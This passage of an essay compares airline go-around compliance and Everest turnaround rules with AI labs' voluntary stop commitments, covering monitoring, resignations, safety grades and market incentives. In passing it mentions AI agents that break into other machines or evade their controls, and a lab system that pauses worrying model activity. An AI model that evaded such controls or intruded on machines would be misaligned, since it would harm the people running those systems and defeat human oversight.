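Of the 128 managers who answered a second survey, 91 per cent worked for companies that analysed data from their flights, but only 45 per cent claimed to know how often their own crews complied. Those who reported a figure from flight data put compliance at 44 per cent on average, about fifteen times the industry rate. Blajev and Curtis think most of these managers were wrong, though some may have worked for unusually careful airlines.

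Most airline policies require a go-around if the aircraft exceeds a single limit, but many monitoring programmes report an approach only when it exceeds two or more. A crew can therefore break the rule by landing after exceeding one limit, without anyone at the company receiving a report.

About half the pilots said that their company reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach. The share was similar among those recalling a landing (45 per cent) and those recalling a go-around (50 per cent), so the prospect of a reprimand doesn't seem to have affected the decision much, probably because it seemed remote. More than a third of the managers did not agree that they debriefed every crew that broke the policy. In terms of the condition qF > g, airlines could in principle detect nearly every breach, but a breach was unlikely to have consequences.

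A few airlines do much better. Blajev and Curtis heard off the record that compliance at a couple of them was close to 100 per cent. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found that compliance varied most from one airline to another, but could not tell whether training, culture or something else explained the difference. If similar pilots flying similar aircraft keep the rule at one airline and break it at another, managers probably have a lot of influence over compliance.

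The project's main recommendations are therefore that airlines set a target for compliance, fit systems that warn the crew automatically, and ask every crew that lands from an unstable approach to explain why, without punishing them. The automatic warnings don't depend on a junior pilot being willing to correct a captain, and Blajev and Curtis think they could be the most effective measure of all.

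After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a similar monitoring system for research. It alerts the company's safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses the activity automatically, Nolan reports. This is stronger than a cockpit alarm because the activity stops unless someone resolves the alert. But the system covers only what a model does during a task, not the company's decisions about capability thresholds and safeguards.

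### Whether staff can enforce a lab's promise

A lab's employees can often see a breach before outsiders can, and the lab can't operate without them. Two resignations in autumn 2026 show what an employee can do alone.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that his post passed 115 million views within about a day.

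David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that OpenAI finds and fixes problems by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as its systems become more powerful, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

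Neither man accused his employer of breaking a particular stop rule. Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture and called it "broken" in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. Coxon objected to the race itself, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he said the two labs cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he did not think Anthropic was cutting corners at the time, but feared that competition would eventually push even a careful lab to do so.

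A penalty deters a breach only if the lab can avoid the penalty by keeping the rule. Anthropic could have followed its policy in full and still lost Coxon. His resignation served as a public warning, but it is hard to see what it changed at the company. Anthropic pledged later in September to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing. But about a week before Coxon left, the company had already promised to say more about pacing in the coming weeks.

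An employee who resigns also gives up a lot, while the lab may lose little. Coxon gave up his shares, and two months later Anthropic raised a record sum from investors. Shares that are about to vest give anyone in his position a strong reason to stay and keep quiet, although giving them up made it harder to dismiss him as self-interested.

Monitoring can also weaken when safety staff leave, because they are the people most likely to notice a broken promise and object to it. The Next Web lists several safety teams at OpenAI that ended when their leaders left. The company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, less than a year after promising the team a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The AGI Readiness team ended that October when Miles Brundage resigned.

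The threat of resignations may still have some effect that outsiders can't see. A chief executive who expects fifty researchers to leave if the company ignores its policy has a reason to follow it, and if the company does follow it, nobody resigns. Sherpas can apply pressure more directly by stopping work. When the Icefall Doctors did so in April 2026, every team had to wait, and the Doctors kept their jobs and influence. Lab employees could collectively promise to do something similar, such as stop work on a model that had crossed a published threshold without the required safeguards. The July letter did not commit its signatories to any such action.

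### Grades that don't measure compliance

Independent scoring could give employees, customers and regulators a shared view of which labs keep their promises. The best-known attempt is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In summer 2026 it gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade, and OpenAI a C. Both got a D+ for existential safety, which covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems.

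According to eWeek, these grades cover policies, governance, risk management, disclosure and other practices together. A lab with a strict policy that it often breaks could therefore get the same grade as a lab with a loose policy that it always follows. A lab could also improve its grade by making a promise it later abandons, if the graders gave credit for the promise first.

A compliance score would look more like the airline figure. For each model, the scorer would record which thresholds the lab tested, what the policy required in response, and whether the lab did it on time. Anthropic has published part of such a record about itself, including the four lapses in its first year, but an outside scorer would need confidential test results to check it. A percentage wouldn't be meaningful because it would rest on only a few models a year, but a list of the requirements a lab met and missed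 would still be more informative than a C+.

### When clients reward caution

The airline evidence counts against client pressure as the main explanation for broken stop rules. Pilots who had landed from an unstable approach rated commercial pressure, such as schedules and passengers' connections, at only 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 4, and those who had gone around rated it 1.4. Both groups rated pressure from colleagues a little higher and pressure from the company lower. Pilots may be reluctant to admit that a timetable influenced them, but even allowing for that, the ratings suggest that a stop rule can fail without anyone demanding that the crew continue.

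Client pressure made turnaround rules harder to keep on Everest because the clients wanted the summit itself. They also had reason to want a careful guide, since they shared the danger, and some did. One of Brice's clients said after the cancellation that he paid for Brice's judgement. But clients choose a guide months before the climb, when they can compare summit records more easily than they can find out how close past clients came to dying.

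AI labs' customers have much less reason than Everest clients to choose a careful supplier. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims could be anyone, so switching to a safer lab doesn't make a company any better protected. Customers do notice when a filter blocks a harmless request. Because caution inconveniences them and gives them almost none of the benefit, the market will usually supply too little caution.

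Customers have a stronger interest in preventing accidents in their own systems. A bank that lets an AI agent work on its computers wants an agent that won't break into other machines or evade its controls. After the incidents of July 2026, careful labs could offer such customers a valuable product, an agent less likely to do these things. Nolan reports that Anthropic had been moving engineers from products to security since April, about 150 by the start of September. Competition may therefore reward labs for controlling rogue agents even though it punishes them for withholding a dangerous ability.

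Investors can lose no more on a lab's shares than they paid for them, even if the damage to everyone else is far larger, but they share in all of the gains. They may still welcome a short pause that prevents an expensive scandal. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in the summer, both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan thought they were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. This kind of pressure can support a delay of a few weeks.

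The IMAX team's funders rewarded waiting because they needed usable pictures. Labs could create a similar incentive through contracts with large customers that require the lab to meet a safety standard before it delivers a new model. A lab that missed the standard would lose revenue, and customers who normally want the model quickly would have a reason to check that the lab had met it.

### Where climbing and AI differ

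The exactness of a limit matters less than it first seems. Airline limits are as exact as a turnaround time, yet crews ignore them, while OpenAI stopped work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model was Critical. The greater problem is that a capability test can leave even the testers unsure, so a lab can break its rule without knowing it. Holden Karnofsky felt enormous pressure at Anthropic to find that models had not crossed the next thresholds. A guide under the same pressure can ignore his turnaround time, but he will still know that it has passed.

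Climbers who turn back can usually try again, and a lab that pauses can train the same model later. OpenAI's delay was far shorter than the wait for another Everest season. But a lab may not regain its position relative to its rivals. If AI speeds up AI research, a rival's lead of a few months could keep growing. How much a lab loses by stopping therefore depends on what other labs do.

The worst harms from AI might not allow a second attempt either. Everest became safer per climber over decades, partly because people learned from earlier deaths. The airlines' 3 per cent figure comes from a huge number of flights, nearly all of which landed safely. Frontier labs have had only a handful of decisions to stop, and an accident large enough for everyone to learn from it could be one the world can't recover from.

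Guides usually share their clients' danger. Lab leaders would share in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but probably not in most cyberattacks or biological attacks that their models made easier. Suppose continuing is worth 1 to whoever decides, and adds an expected harm of 10 spread over everybody affected. A guide who bears a fifth of that harm loses 2 and has a reason to turn round without any outside penalty. If a lab's leaders and owners together bear a fiftieth of it, they lose 0.2 and still come out ahead. With H for the total expected harm and s for the decision-maker's share, the condition for keeping the rule becomes

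qF > g − sH.

With these numbers, only an expected penalty above 0.8 would deter the lab, while the guide needs no penalty. The example assumes that the lab and the guide both judge the harm correctly, but Hall and Fischer did not.

The people at risk from AI also have fewer ways to protect themselves. Hutchison and his two companions could go down without waiting for Hall to turn the whole team round. Someone harmed by a misused model may never have bought anything from the lab or heard of its policy. This is a reason for stronger outside enforcement at AI labs than on Everest, and it makes Everest a poor guide to what governments should leave to the companies.

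### The case for judgement over fixed rules

Most of the voluntary stops in the table came from someone's judgement. Brice weighed several hazards that no single limit could have covered, and Anthropic paused twice after removing its written commitment. A defender of judgement could fairly argue that good leaders stop when they need to, and that a fixed rule mainly turns back people who would have been safe.

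In aviation, going around has its own dangers. Pilots report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. A rule that forces crews to abandon nearly harmless approaches may therefore add risk. Many pilots also find the rule unrealistic, and think they can safely correct their speed and rate of descent until they are down to about 500 feet. Blajev and Curtis warn that too many rules make crews cynical, and that crews then start to ignore even the important ones.

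Air Canada acted on this argument by keeping its goal of a stable approach by 500 feet but requiring a go-around only if the aircraft was still unstable at 200 feet. Its *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* reports that landings from unstable approaches fell by 74 per cent, although the rates it gives, 1.10 in 2019 and 0.36 later, imply 67 per cent. Some of the fall may reflect the lower limit, which gives crews another 300 feet to correct the approach before it counts as a breach. But it also became much less common for aircraft to fly too high above the proper path between 1,000 and 200 feet, which suggests the flying itself improved. The pandemic began at about the same time and may have affected both figures.

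A second change shows how easily a new limit can reduce the number of breaches. Between 2021 and 2023 Air Canada recorded 153 landings more than 3,000 feet down the runway. Only two of those landings went past its new limit, which depends on the aircraft's performance and can be as much as 4,000 feet. Air Canada counts this as a 99 per cent reduction in exposure to go-arounds. The new rule may well be better, but the number of breaches fell because the airline changed the limit. Air Canada made the change after a study lasting about two years, whereas Anthropic rewrote its policy when it was already struggling to show that its latest model was below a threshold.

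People relying on judgement often err in a predictable direction, towards continuing. Pilots who had landed from an unstable approach tended to agree afterwards that they should have decided differently, scoring 4.2 out of 6 on average, against 1.4 for those who had gone around. Brice and Madison judged well, but they did so in camp, and bad judgements that end without harm are rarely reported. Their cases support leaving decisions to judgement while people still have time and distance from the goal. They are weak evidence about how well a guide would judge at the South Summit at two o'clock, or a lab with a finished model waiting for release.

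Airlines can decide in advance when crews may depart from a rule. Blajev and Curtis give the example of a company that requires a go-around unless the aircraft touches down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway the crew could extend this to ten seconds, but only if everyone agrees before the descent and the runway exceeds the required length by a percentage the company has already set. A lab could similarly write its exceptions before testing a model and require the agreement of someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive.

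The Civil Aviation Authority also says that a captain who wants to continue an unstable approach should be able to name a specific hazard that makes going around more dangerous on that occasion, and commercial pressure doesn't count. But a crew should never be penalised for going around, which AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) also recommends. Under a similar rule on Everest, a guide could turn round a client who looked ill at 11 a.m., but a clear sky wouldn't justify leading a healthy client on past 2 p.m.
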